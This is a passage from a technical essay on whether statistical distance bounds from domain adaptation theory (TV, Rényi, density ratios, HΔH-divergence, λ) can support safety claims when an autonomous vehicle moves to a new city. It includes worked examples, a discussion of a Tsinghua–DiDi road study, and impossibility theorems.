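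Rₜ ≤ w_max × Rₛ

This limit is easy to check without Hölder's inequality. If no scenario is more than w_max times as common in the target area as in the source area, then no type of failure is either.

For the city in summer and winter, the largest ratio is 14/9. The source failure rate is 9.9 per million, so the winter rate is at most 15.4 per million. The true rate is 14.9.

Unlike the TV bound, the ratio bound depends on the direction of the move. In the four-scenario example, moving from the source to the target gives a largest ratio of 100, for flooded roads. In the opposite direction, the largest ratio is 0.70/0.60, or about 1.17, for plain following, so that move raises the failure rate by at most 17 percent.

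Cryptographers have run into the same problem with small probabilities. They often prove a scheme secure by replacing one probability distribution with a similar one and showing that an attacker's chance of success cannot change much. *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography* (Bai, Lepoint and colleagues, 2017) explains that a proof based on TV is useful only if TV is smaller than the attacker's probability of success, which may be tiny. A proof based on the Rényi divergence can tolerate a much larger difference between the distributions. In one of the paper's examples, this lets a signature scheme use less storage. The paper also notes that Pinsker's inequality helps with unlikely events only if KL is very small.

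Authors scale the Rényi divergence differently, so a number from one paper may not fit a formula from another. For the four-scenario example, D₂ is 0.73 under the definition above. Mansour and colleagues take logarithms in base 2, which gives 1.05. Bai and colleagues use the exponential of D₂, which is 2.08.

Multiplication accounts only for the change in the mix of scenarios. If the conditional failure rates also differ between the areas, the developer must add the average change in those rates, weighted by the target area's mix, and that average must also be below one in a million.

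### The bounds on the four-scenario example

| Bound | Limit on target failure rate | Multiple of true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Source rate plus √(KL/2) | 0.19 | 1,900 |
| Source rate plus TV | 0.10 | 970 |
| Rényi, α = 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 24 |
| Source rate plus 0.01 × TV | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 10 |
| Rényi, α = 10 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 |
| Largest density ratio × source rate | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 |
| True rate | 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |

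The fourth row assumes the developer knows that no conditional failure rate exceeds 1 in 100. The other bounds need only the source failure rate and the two mixes of scenarios.

With α = 2, the bound contains the square root of the source failure rate. Even if the areas are identical, so that D₂ is zero, it limits a failure rate of 2.9 per million only to 1,700 per million. A bound based on χ² avoids this particular flaw. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the difference between the two rates gives

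Rₜ ≤ Rₛ + √(χ² · Rₛ · (1 − Rₛ))

The χ² bound adds a second term to the source failure rate, and this term shrinks as failures become rarer. When the areas are identical, χ² is zero and the bound equals the source failure rate, but with any difference between them the bound again depends on the square root of that rate. In the four-scenario example, the χ² bound is 1.8 × 10⁻³, somewhat better than the Rényi bound with α = 2.

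Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, describe the same difficulty in simulations of rare events such as a buffer overflow in a computer network. They study how much a slight change to the model changes an event's probability, as a fraction of that probability. The standard Cramér–Rao bound on this relative change is proportional to one over the square root of the probability, so it contains a factor of 1,000 for a one-in-a-million event. They call this bound "rather useless" because they expect the real relative change to be of order one. Their alternative adjusts α to the rarity of the event. A higher α also helps in the four-scenario example, where going from 2 to 10 lowers the bound by a factor of six.

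For the given mixes and source failure rate, the bound based on the largest ratio cannot be improved. If all 2.9 failures per million source scenarios had happened on flooded roads, the vehicle would fail on 2.9 percent of flooded roads, and its target failure rate would be 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, which equals the bound. The true rate is lower because about two thirds of the source failures happened in other scenarios. A developer who has recorded where the failures occurred can use that information, for instance by keeping the power of r in Hölder's inequality instead of replacing it with r, which lowers the bound for α = 2 to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. But this requires an estimate of every conditional failure rate, and a developer who has those estimates can calculate the target failure rate directly.

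Even the best of these bounds requires a lot of evidence. With a largest ratio of 100, a claim of one failure per million in the target area requires a source failure rate of at most one in 100 million. Showing that with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 million scenarios without a failure. With α = 2 it would take about 6 trillion, and with the TV bound no amount of driving in the source area would be enough.

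### Scenarios that the source area never produced

Suppose one scenario in 1,000 in the target city involves a tram sharing lanes with cars, and the source city has no trams. The density ratio for trams is then 0.001 divided by zero, so the largest ratio is infinite, as are KL, χ² and the Rényi divergence for every α above 1. The TV bound stays finite, and trams raise it by at most 0.001. An infinite bound is correct if the only evidence is a multiple of the source failure rate, because no number of failure-free miles without trams shows how the vehicle behaves near a tram.

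*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) treats scenarios that are absent from the source area separately. Its theorem concerns a weighted vote among many predictors. For a single predictor, it reduces to the Rényi bound, computed only over scenarios that occur in the source area, plus a term η for the rest. This term is the share of target scenarios that never occur in the source area, multiplied by the worst failure rate that any predictor under consideration has on them, so it can never exceed that share. Germain and colleagues say that one can hardly estimate the error on these scenarios without extra assumptions.

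If tram scenarios replace only plain following, the largest ratio among the other scenarios is still 100. The bound is then 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.001, or about 1.3 × 10⁻³. Most of it comes from trams, even though they appear in only one scenario in 1,000, so the developer at least knows what to test. If separate tests showed that the vehicle fails in at most one tram scenario in 1,000, the 0.001 term would fall to 10⁻⁶.

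Scenarios that are very rare in the source area, but not absent, cause nearly as much trouble. Suppose flooded roads make up one source scenario in 10 million instead of one in 10,000, and night crossings make up the difference. The target area's true failure rate is still 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ because the target area hasn't changed. But the ratio for flooded roads is now 100,000, and the bound based on the largest ratio rises to 0.19, which is worse than the TV bound. With α = 2 the bound is 0.04, because the power average gives less weight to a high ratio that occurs very rarely in the source area. The best choice of α therefore depends on the two areas.

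A million source scenarios would contain 0.1 such floods on average. The developer's record would probably contain none, so nobody could tell from it whether the ratio is 100,000 or infinite. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) proves limits on the error in estimating ratios that have no maximum, provided the samples are large enough. When the ratio has no maximum, the bound based on the largest ratio is useless, but a Rényi bound still works if its power average is finite.

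A developer might try to remove a high ratio by using broader categories. If night crossings and flooded roads in the original example are merged into one category, "difficult conditions", its share is 0.10 in the source area and 0.20 in the target area, and the largest ratio falls from 100 to 2. The bound would then be 5.8 per million, well below the true rate of 103 per million. This bound is wrong because the failure rate within the merged category differs between the areas. Floods make up a larger part of the category in the target area, so the vehicle fails about 25 times as often in "difficult conditions" there.

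The Wasserstein bound can cover conditions that never occurred in the source area. If the source area had rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour and the target area has up to 11, the density ratio is infinite, but the probability only has to move a short distance. With no data above 10, the bound relies on the smoothness condition to limit how much worse the vehicle can perform at 11. The guidance subsystem that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4 had no such limit, and no value of K estimated from Ariane 4 flights would have predicted its failure.

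## Whether the distance between two areas can be measured

The worked examples so far assume that the developer knows how often each scenario occurs in both areas. In practice the developer has only samples from recorded drives. Measurement still looks feasible, because the distances depend on how often scenarios occur and not on whether the vehicle handled them well, so the recordings don't need labels. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, note that people can usually collect unlabelled data from a target domain, while labels are harder to obtain. A few cars with sensors can record a new city before anyone knows how the automated system would fail there.

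### From a classifier's accuracy to a distance

The usual method relies on a classifier, here a program that receives one recorded scenario and guesses which area it came from. It has four steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of scenarios from the two areas and mark each with its area of origin.
2. Train the classifier on some of them.
3. Measure its accuracy, a, on the rest.
4. Compute 2a − 1.

If the two areas have the same mix of scenarios, no classifier can tell them apart better than by guessing, so a is ½ and the result is 0. If they share no scenarios, a perfect classifier exists and the result can reach 1.

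To see how this relates to TV, let A be the set of scenarios that the classifier assigns to the source area. The classifier is right about source scenarios inside A and target scenarios outside it, so

a = ½ · Pₛ(A) + ½ · (1 − Pₜ(A))

and therefore

2a − 1 = Pₛ(A) − Pₜ(A)

The right-hand side is the difference between the probabilities of one event, A, in the two areas. TV is the largest such difference over all events. So 2a − 1 cannot exceed TV, and it equals TV only for the best possible classifier.

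In the four-scenario example, the best classifier assigns plain following to the source area and everything else to the target area. It correctly classifies 70 percent of source scenarios and 40 percent of target scenarios, which gives an accuracy of 55 percent and a distance of 0.10, the true TV. A weaker classifier might fail to detect the water on flooded roads and treat those scenarios as plain following. Missing this most dangerous scenario type would lower its accuracy by only half a percentage point, to 54.5 percent, and the distance to 0.09.

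### A lower limit in place of an upper one

A similarity claim requires an upper limit on the distance, but the classifier gives only a lower limit, apart from sampling error. Using this lower limit in a bound can produce a false result. For instance, a classifier that has learned nothing is 50 percent accurate, which gives an estimated distance of zero. In the four-scenario example, the bound on the target failure rate would then be 2.9 per million, while the true rate is 103 per million.

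Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell apart Amazon product reviews from different departments. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate is a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence between the samples, whereas their theorem needs an upper bound. Computing an upper bound would have required finding the classifiers in H that separate the samples best, which is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers. They used the estimate because it required only ordinary training. It also correlated well with how much accuracy a review classifier lost when moved between departments, so it may be a reasonable way to rank candidate cities by how different they look.

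The direction of the error also gives a developer who wants a small distance an incentive to use a poor classifier, for example one trained on too little data. Ordinary statistical tests for a difference between two samples have the same weakness. Hore and Barber (2026) point out in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* that failing to detect a difference does not establish that two distributions are similar.

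A lower limit on the distance between two areas can refute a claim that they are similar. If a classifier tells the areas apart with 60 percent accuracy on fresh data, and the test set is large enough to rule out luck, the total variation distance (TV) is about 0.20 or more. A safety case is then wrong if it assumes a TV of 0.05.

### Why samples alone give no upper limit on TV

Hore and Barber prove that, without further assumptions, no method can turn recordings into a useful upper limit on TV, however many recordings there are. They consider any procedure that takes samples from two distributions and returns a number that is at least the true TV with, say, 95 percent probability, whatever the distributions are. A procedure that always returns 1 is valid, since TV is never larger than 1. They show that for continuous distributions, every valid procedure must return 1 at least 95 percent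 of the time. This holds for any sample size, even when each data point is a single measurement, and even when the two distributions are identical.

Suppose two cities have exactly the same mix of scenarios, and a developer records a million scenarios in each. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so no two recordings match exactly. Now suppose two other cities each have a fixed list of 10¹⁵ possible scenarios, all equally likely, drawn at random from the original mix. The two lists have no scenario in common, so the TV between these cities is 1. But a million recordings from one of them look just like a million from an original city unless some scenario appears twice, which has a probability of about 1 in 2,000. A valid procedure must return 1 for the cities with lists at least 95 percent of the time. Because the recordings almost always look the same, it must return 1 for the original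 cities almost as often. The lists can be made long enough that a repeat is arbitrarily unlikely, so the rate for the original cities must also be at least 95 percent.

*On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) argues that total variation (TV) is hard to estimate from samples because it compares two distributions on every possible event, and no finite sample can check them all. The paper offers two substitutes that can be estimated reliably from samples, but both are lower bounds on TV.

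The imaginary cities are unrealistic, and a developer could rule them out by assuming that real traffic has a more regular distribution. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that under one strong assumption of this kind, that both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the average shortfall of a classifier-based estimate shrinks at a known rate as the samples grow. But traffic is not Gaussian. It has many separate clusters, and the rare ones may matter most. According to the same paper, TV is also much easier to estimate when it is large, so the method works best on cities that are too different for anyone to claim they are similar.

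Hore and Barber propose a weaker assumption-free alternative called blurred TV, which is the TV between the two distributions after the same kind of random noise is added to every observation. Blurred TV never exceeds ordinary TV. It approaches ordinary TV as the noise shrinks and zero as the noise grows. Samples do give valid upper limits on blurred TV, but these limits become weak when each observation consists of many measurements that vary independently.

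For driving, the noise might shift each recorded gap between vehicles by a metre or so. Blurred TV can replace TV in the bound for a fixed system if the vehicle's conditional failure rate is smooth enough to be written as an average over such shifts. A vehicle that fails only in a narrow band of conditions, such as low sun at one particular angle, doesn't meet this requirement. The developer therefore has to use knowledge of the vehicle to justify the amount of noise, because enough noise would make the blurred TV between any two cities small.

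### What a limited class of classifiers buys

The HΔH-divergence avoids the impossibility result because it compares fewer events, provided that H has a finite Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which H contains every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For example, the rules "slow down if the rain is heavier than t", one for each threshold t, have a VC dimension of 1. For a single scenario, some rule gives yes and another gives no, but for two scenarios with different rain, no threshold gives yes for the lighter rain and no for the heavier. A linear classifier with 99 features has a VC dimension of 100, and large neural networks have far higher ones.

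A class with a finite VC dimension can't separate the two imaginary cities, because it is not flexible enough to pick out 10¹⁵ scattered points. What it can separate in a large sample, it can also separate in the whole population, to a similar degree. Ben-David and colleagues make this precise for the H-divergence, which compares the sets on which a single member of H answers yes. With m scenarios from each area and VC dimension d, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

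d_H ≤ d̂_H + 4 · √((d · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here d̂_H is the divergence between the two samples, and the last term allows for sampling error. This gives an upper limit, which is needed to support a similarity claim.

With d = 100, a million scenarios from each area and 95 percent confidence, ln(2m) is 14.5, the numerator is about 1,455, and the slack is 4 × √0.001455, or about 0.15. The H-divergence runs from 0 to 2, so this slack is about 0.076 on the scale of TV. Even if the two samples showed no difference, the developer could claim only that the distance is below 0.076, which allows 76,000 extra failures per million scenarios. For the HΔH-divergence, the theorem uses 2d in place of d, so the slack is larger.

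Reducing the slack to one in a million takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ scenarios from each area. At ten seconds per scenario, a single vehicle would need some 20 billion years to collect them in each area. The constants in the formula are generous, so a sharper analysis would lower this number, but not by enough to make the measurement practical. Even for a single event that happens in about half of all scenarios, such as the presence of another car within 30 metres, estimating the difference in frequency between two areas to within one in a million, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 2 trillion scenarios from each.

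The computational problem also affects the formula, which starts from d̂_H, the largest difference that any member of H can find between the samples. A trained classifier may find a smaller one. A developer who substitutes the classifier's figure for d̂_H has allowed for sampling error but not for poor training.

### Counting scenario types

A developer can also sort scenarios into a fixed list of types and count them, as in the four-scenario example. Hore and Barber's result for continuous distributions then does not apply, and counting works well if there are few types. On average, the TV between the observed shares is at least the TV between the true shares. With a million scenarios from each area, a standard inequality gives a 95 percent margin of about 0.0017, so the developer in the example could establish an upper limit of about 0.102. This limit covers only the shares of the four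 types, and the full scenarios may differ much more because sorting discards detail.

Finer types preserve more detail but require more data. In *Estimating the Unseen*, Valiant and Valiant (2015) describe two samples of 1,000 draws from the same 10,000 equally likely types. Each sample contains at most a tenth of the types, and only about 1 percent appear in both. Comparing the observed shares directly would give a total variation (TV) distance of about 0.91, although the true value is zero. Overstating the distance is an error on the safe side, but an estimate this far off is useless.

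Valiant and Valiant developed an estimator that improves on direct counting by inferring how many types the samples have missed. For k types, it needs a number of samples proportional to k/log k. They also proved that below some multiple of k/log k, no estimator can reliably get within 0.49 of the true TV, which is barely better than always guessing 0.5, since that guess is within 0.5 without any data. The improvement over direct counting is modest. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) shows that the best estimator with n samples performs about as well as direct counting with n · ln n samples, so a million samples with the best estimator are about as good as 14 million with direct counting.

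Detecting a difference between two areas takes far fewer samples than measuring its size. *The Power of Linear Estimators* (Valiant and Valiant, 2011) contrasts the two tasks, and *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) works out the cases in between. The table leaves out constant factors and assumes a fixed threshold for "clearly different".

| Task | Samples needed | For a million types | For a billion types |
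|---|---|---|---|
| Tell identical from clearly different, one mix known | √k | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Tell identical from clearly different, both mixes unknown | k^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Tell fairly close from clearly different | k/ln k | 72,000 | 48 million |

Passing one of the tests that need fewer samples is evidence that two areas are not clearly different. But these tests are only required to pass areas that are identical or nearly identical, and real cities never are. Canonne and colleagues find that, when there are a million types and one area's mix is known, such a test can tolerate a difference of roughly 0.001 without needing more samples. A developer whose two cities differ by more than that needs a tolerant test, which accepts any pair closer than one threshold and rejects any pair farther apart than a second, larger one. The number of samples it needs depends on the first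 threshold divided by the square of the second. When both thresholds are small, making each ten times smaller multiplies the dominant part of that number by a hundred.

Density ratios are easier to estimate well enough, because they multiply the source failure rate and so need only relative accuracy. In the four-scenario example, a million scenarios from each area would include about 100 flooded roads in the source and 10,000 in the target. The estimated ratio is 100, but given sampling error, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere between about 80 and 125. Using 125 instead of 100 raises the bound on the target failure rate from 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is a tolerable increase. A million scenarios from each area are therefore enough to make the ratio bound usable where its assumptions hold.

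### The Tsinghua and DiDi road test

In August 2026, Lu, Wang and colleagues from Tsinghua University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi applied the classifier method to real automated driving in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*. They wanted to compare software releases fairly, because a release that has driven in easier traffic than another may look better even if it isn't.

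Their main dataset contains about 177,000 recorded cut-ins, in which another road user moves into the automated vehicle's path. Each recording lasts 10 to 15 seconds. A neural network compressed each one into 64 numbers, from which a second network had to reconstruct the movements of the surrounding traffic and predict quantities such as the time to collision. The researchers then trained a classifier on these numbers to tell two sets of recordings apart. Both sets used the same software release, so that differences would come mainly from the surroundings.

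| Comparison | Accuracy | Estimated lower limit on TV |
|---|---|---|
| Different weeks, same region | 53.3% | 0.067 |
| Different regions, same week | 66.5% | 0.330 |

Lu and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier and varied the amount and balance of the training data, and in every case the regions were on average easier to tell apart than the weeks. The accuracies themselves are less stable than this ordering. The average accuracy for weeks was 54.9 percent across the six kinds of classifier, and the average for regions was 70.9 percent across different balances of training data. Each classifier gives a lower limit on the distance, so the higher accuracies are more informative, and 70.9 percent would put the distance between the regions at about 0.42. The true distance may be larger still, because the classifier receives only 64 numbers per scenario.

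For the weeks, the researchers then corrected a performance measure, which records whether a scenario exceeded a threshold on DiDi's in-house discomfort score. About 6 percent of cut-ins did. Their method identifies groups of similar scenarios that are more common in one week than in the other, such as U-turns in one period and cut-ins by large vehicles in another. It then weights each source scenario in such a group by the ratio of the group's shares in the two weeks, up to a cap, and recalculates the discomfort rate. The corrected rates for two later periods were within 1 percent of the observed rates, in relative terms.

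The correction depends on how far each scenario is compressed. The classifier's accuracy stayed between 54 and 56 percent with 10, 64 or 128 numbers per scenario. But with 10 numbers, the method found groups that hardly overlapped with the original ones, and with 128 it found no groups, so there was nothing to correct. Lu and colleagues could choose among these versions because they had the true discomfort rate for the later weeks, which a developer would not have for a city it has not yet entered.

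A second experiment covered all kinds of driving, with about 90,000 scenarios on each of three days. Discomfort events occurred in 1.10 percent of scenarios on the first day, 1.15 percent on the second and 1.18 percent on the third. Using the first day's rate for the other two would have given errors of 4.2 and 6.5 percent, and the correction reduced these to 0.6 and 1.0 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each day had only about 1,000 events. If the scenarios are independent, the second and third days differ from the first by only about 1 and 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone could produce differences of that size, and if it did, the correction was so accurate partly by luck.

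The study does not correct for differences between regions, which is the case that matters for expansion. The method applies a correction only when the classifier's accuracy is below about 60 percent, because above that level the differences are too widespread to isolate. For the two regions, accuracy was 66.5 percent.

As in the four-scenario example, the distance between weeks was far larger than the change in outcomes. In one comparison, Lu and colleagues measured a distance of 0.068, while the discomfort rate changed from 6.24 to 6.08 percent. That is a difference of 0.0016, so the distance was more than 40 times as large as the change it is supposed to limit.

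None of these experiments measured crashes. At 90,000 scenarios a day, a failure rate of one per million would produce about one failure every 11 days. Checking a corrected failure rate to within 1 percent would take around 10,000 failures, or about 10 billion scenarios. The study supports reweighting for common events within one region, but it did not test reweighting for rare and serious failures or for a move to another region.

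### Recordings from before the launch

The researchers kept the software release fixed because a recorded scenario depends on the vehicle's own driving as well as its surroundings. Other drivers cut in more often when a car leaves a long gap ahead than when it follows closely. Before a launch, however, a developer has no driverless recordings from the target area, only recordings made with a human driving or with a supervisor ready to take over from the automated system.

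If the developer compares target-area recordings made with a human driver or supervisor with driverless recordings from the source area, the classifier may succeed by recognising the style of driving. Two identical cities would then look different. The measured distance could also be too small, because human drivers may avoid an awkward junction and supervisors may take over before a dangerous situation develops. The target recordings would then lack scenarios that the driverless vehicle will meet.

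Recording both areas with the same kind of driver solves part of the problem, but it measures the distance for that driver rather than for the driverless vehicle. Another option is to compare only what Lu and colleagues call the context, meaning the road, the mix of traffic and the initial positions of other road users. This removes most of the influence of driving style but ignores how each scenario unfolds.

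The sample also depends on when it was recorded. A developer who records a new city for a month in spring has data only for that month. In the DiDi data, a classifier could distinguish one week from another even with region and software fixed.

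## The unknown term for shared right behaviour

The distances discussed so far compare how often scenarios occur in two areas. They do not depend on what a driver should do in those scenarios. The bounds account for that in a separate term. In the HΔH bound, this term is λ, the smallest sum of source and target error that any one member of H can reach. In the bound for a fixed system, it is the average change in conditional failure rate.

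λ is small if a single driving program would do well in both areas, even if nobody has built that program. Ben-David and colleagues treat it as the formal measure of adaptability. If λ is large, nobody can expect to get a good target predictor by minimising source error. The fixed-system term is about the vehicle under assessment, and how much more often it fails in the same types of scenario after the move.

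A difference between two areas can raise a vehicle's conditional failure rate without raising λ. San Francisco permits right turns at a red light, and Manhattan does not. A program that never makes these turns is legal in both, so the difference in law need not raise λ. But a vehicle that turns wherever San Francisco permits it would break the law in Manhattan, and its conditional failure rate would rise. Conversely, fog so thick that every program fails in both areas makes λ large but leaves the vehicle's conditional failure rate unchanged from one area to the other.

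### A local convention for left turns

In the four-scenario example, the vehicle fails in one in a million unprotected left turns in both areas. Suppose instead that oncoming drivers in the target city customarily let the first car waiting to turn left go before them when the light turns green. The vehicle waits, as it did in its home area, and about once in 1,000 turns the driver behind, expecting it to move, runs into it.

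Left turns make up 20 percent of scenarios in both areas, so they now cause 200 failures per million target scenarios instead of 0.2. The true failure rate rises from 1.03 × 10⁻⁴ to about 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. No scenario's share has changed, so TV is still 0.10 and the largest density ratio is still 100. The bound based on that ratio is still 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is now below the true rate.

The ratio bound fails because it assumes that conditional failure rates stay the same. The missing term is 0.20 × (0.001 − 0.000001), or about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, and adding it gives a valid bound of 4.9 × 10⁻⁴. The TV bound of 0.10 is still above the true rate, but only because it was already so loose.

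A more detailed scenario description might reveal the custom. If it recorded whether oncoming cars pause at a green light, the data from the two cities would differ, and a classifier might detect the difference. But nothing would indicate to the developer that this difference, among the others, causes two thirds of the failures.

### Why unlabelled recordings cannot reveal the term

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives a short proof that no method can avoid depending on λ without target labels. The proof uses two possible target areas, each with exactly the same mix of inputs as the source area. The right answers in the first are the same as in the source area, and in the second they are all reversed. λ can be 0 in the first case, but it is 1 in the second, because a predictor that is right about an input in the source area is wrong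 about it in the target area.

A learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data gets the same information in both cases. If its predictor is nearly always right in the first, it is nearly always wrong in the second.

Klivans and colleagues study learners that either reject the target data as too different or output a predictor with a guarantee on its target error. Such a learner must accept, with high probability, when the two input distributions are identical, so rejecting the data can't solve the reversed case. The guarantee is therefore a multiple of λ plus a small margin, and for one general method it is 32λ + ε. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict a number. Its guarantee also contains λ, which remains unknown to the learner.

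Klivans and colleagues reasonably call the fully reversed case contrived, but a reversal limited to one type of scenario is ordinary, and the same argument applies to that part of the driving.

Estimating λ requires the target error of the best joint predictor, which source data can't provide. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. The same is true of a finished vehicle. To show with 95 percent confidence that its conditional failure rates have risen by no more than one in a million on average, a developer would need roughly 3 million target scenarios without a failure, which would already show that the target failure rate is at most one in a million.

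Redko and colleagues mark 16 of the 24 groups of bounds in their survey as containing a term that cannot be estimated, and add that measuring it usually takes at least some labelled target data. The Rényi bound is an exception only because it assumes that the right answers are the same in both areas.

### The odd and even points

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that neither a better learning algorithm nor the assumption of covariate shift makes λ unnecessary. Their simplest example uses inputs on a line and predictors that output 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. In driving terms, the input could be the length of a gap in oncoming traffic, with 1 meaning "wait" and 0 meaning "go".

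Number 2,000 evenly spaced gap lengths from 0 to 1,999. The source area has only the odd-numbered gaps, all equally likely, and the right answer is always "go". The target area has only the even-numbered gaps, also equally likely, and the right answer is always "wait". The areas then have the following properties:

- **Covariate shift holds.** No gap occurs in both areas, so no gap has a right answer that changes.
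- **Each area has a perfect predictor.** A threshold of 0 always goes, and a threshold above 1,999 always waits.
- **The HΔH-divergence is tiny.** Two thresholds disagree on the gaps between them. Odd and even gaps alternate, so any such stretch contains at most one more of one kind than of the other. Its probability differs between the areas by at most 1 in 1,000, which makes ½ d_HΔH equal to 0.001.
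- **A predictor that is perfect in the source area fails in the target area.** It has to go at gap 1, so its threshold is no higher than 1. It then goes at every even gap from 2 upwards, and its target error is at least 0.999.

λ accounts for the failure. Each time the threshold moves up past one more even gap and one more odd gap, it corrects one target answer and spoils one source answer, so no threshold brings the sum of the two errors below 0.999. The HΔH bound for the source-trained predictor is 0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1, which is true and useless. (The paper gives slightly different constants, but with more points the distance still approaches 0 and λ still approaches 1.)

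The TV between the areas would have been a warning. It is 1, and the density ratio is infinite, because the areas have no inputs in common. The HΔH-divergence does not reflect this lack of overlap because a threshold cannot pick out every second point. The same limitation makes the divergence measurable from samples.

Whether a gap is odd or even serves as a hidden marker of which city the car is in. Real cities can have rules that depend on such a marker, although no real street has a right answer that flips with every tiny change in the gap.

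### What the two theorems rule out

Ben-David and colleagues turn the example into two theorems, one for each of the assumptions that might accompany covariate shift. In both theorems, however strict the assumptions, there are source and target areas for which every learner can fail, no matter how many labelled source samples and unlabelled target samples it has. For each learner, some labelling rule meets the assumptions and gives that learner a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½.

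The theorem on λ shows that covariate shift and a small HΔH-divergence are not enough to guarantee a low error in the target area. Its proof uses the odd and even points with two possible target areas. The right answer is always "wait" in one and always "go" in the other. Both satisfy covariate shift, and the learner gets the same data in both. Whatever the learner outputs, its errors in the two areas add up to 1, so at least one error is ½ or more.

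The theorem on distance shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough either. Here the target area consists entirely of inputs that are very rare in the source area. A predictor's answer on those inputs hardly affects its source error, so λ is small whichever answer is right in the target area. Alternating points again prevent the learner from finding out which of the two answers is right.

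| Assumptions, without target labels | Enough to guarantee success? |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift and small HΔH-divergence | No |
| Covariate shift and small λ | No |
| Small HΔH-divergence and small λ | Yes |
| Covariate shift and small TV | Yes |

The last row follows from the first bound in the 2009 paper, because the term for changed answers is zero under covariate shift. It is of little practical help to a developer, who cannot get a useful upper limit on TV from recordings alone.

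*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* also shows that reweighting, the kind of correction that the Tsinghua and DiDi researchers applied to their discomfort rates, can increase error in the target area. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the right answer is 1 everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99, where it is 0. All target inputs lie above 0.99. The best threshold for the source area is 0.97, with 1 as the answer below it and 0 above, which gets the top 1 percent of inputs wrong. Reweighting the source data to resemble the target makes those inputs dominant, so the learner moves its threshold to 1. This cuts the target error from 1 to 0 if the right answer there is still 1, but raises it from 0 to 1 if the right answer there is 0. The unlabelled recordings are identical in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which rule holds.

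These worst-case results show that some unfavourable labelling rule exists, but they don't show that such rules are common, and Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation clearly works in practice. The theorems also stop applying once a learner has labelled target data or can justify a further assumption about how the areas are related. They do rule out treating transfer as proved in a safety case on the basis of a small measured HΔH-divergence and an assertion of covariate shift.

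### Hardness when the areas overlap

The areas in the odd and even points example do not overlap. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) considers areas that do, and finds that the required number of samples can still grow without limit.

The following case meets their conditions. The source area has very many equally likely scenarios. The right answer is "wait" in half of them and "go" in the other half, with no pattern. The target area consists of one of these halves, and the learner doesn't know which. No scenario is more than twice as common in the target area as in the source area, and covariate shift holds. H contains only "always wait" and "always go", so the HΔH-divergence is zero and one of the two predictors is perfect in the target area.

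A single labelled target scenario would settle the matter. Without one, the learner has to wait until an unlabelled target scenario matches a source scenario whose answer it knows. As Redko and colleagues state the theorem, no learner can reach target error ε with failure probability δ if the two samples together number fewer than

√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

where |X| is the number of possible scenarios. With a trillion scenarios, ε = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 840,000. The square root appears for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

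The result is less worrying for a finished vehicle. Both members of H are wrong in half of all source scenarios, so λ is ½, whereas a finished vehicle might fail in only one source scenario in a million. Under covariate shift, if the density ratio is at most 2, its failure rate can at most double. But the developer has to know that the ratio is at most 2, and Redko and colleagues conclude from the theorem that useful estimates of such ratios need prohibitively large samples.

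Assuming that similar scenarios have similar right answers would help. If each scenario is described by d numbers between 0 and 1, and the labelling rule has Lipschitz constant L, the minimum number of samples becomes √((L + 1)^d · (1 − 2(ε + δ))). For 64 numbers, as in the DiDi study, and L = 3, that is about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ samples. The minimum is small when there are few numbers per scenario, but the known guarantees still require many samples. One covers a predictor that copies the answer of the most similar source scenario and needs no target data. With three numbers per scenario, L = 3, a density ratio of at most 2, a target error of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, this guarantee requires about 5 × 10¹⁹ labelled source scenarios.

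Ben-David and Urner also show that unlabelled target recordings can reduce the number of labels needed if the right answer never changes within a small distance. Their method divides the space of scenarios into boxes, discards source scenarios from boxes that contain no recorded target scenario, and trains on the rest. The number of labels needed then returns to its usual level, but the number of unlabelled recordings needed still grows with the number of boxes, which rises exponentially with d.

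Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, object that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare cases. They instead assume a probability distribution over all combinations of source area, target area and labelling rule, and derive the learner with the lowest average error. In the odd-and-even example, if this distribution gives "go" a 99 percent chance of being right in the target area and "wait" a 1 percent chance, the best learner answers "go" and has an average target error of 1 percent.

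This is a sensible way to reason about typical cases, but the 1 percent comes entirely from the assumed distribution, since the recordings fit both rules equally well. To support a claim of one failure per million in such a case, an assessor would need to justify giving the unfavourable rule a probability of at most one in a million.

### School buses

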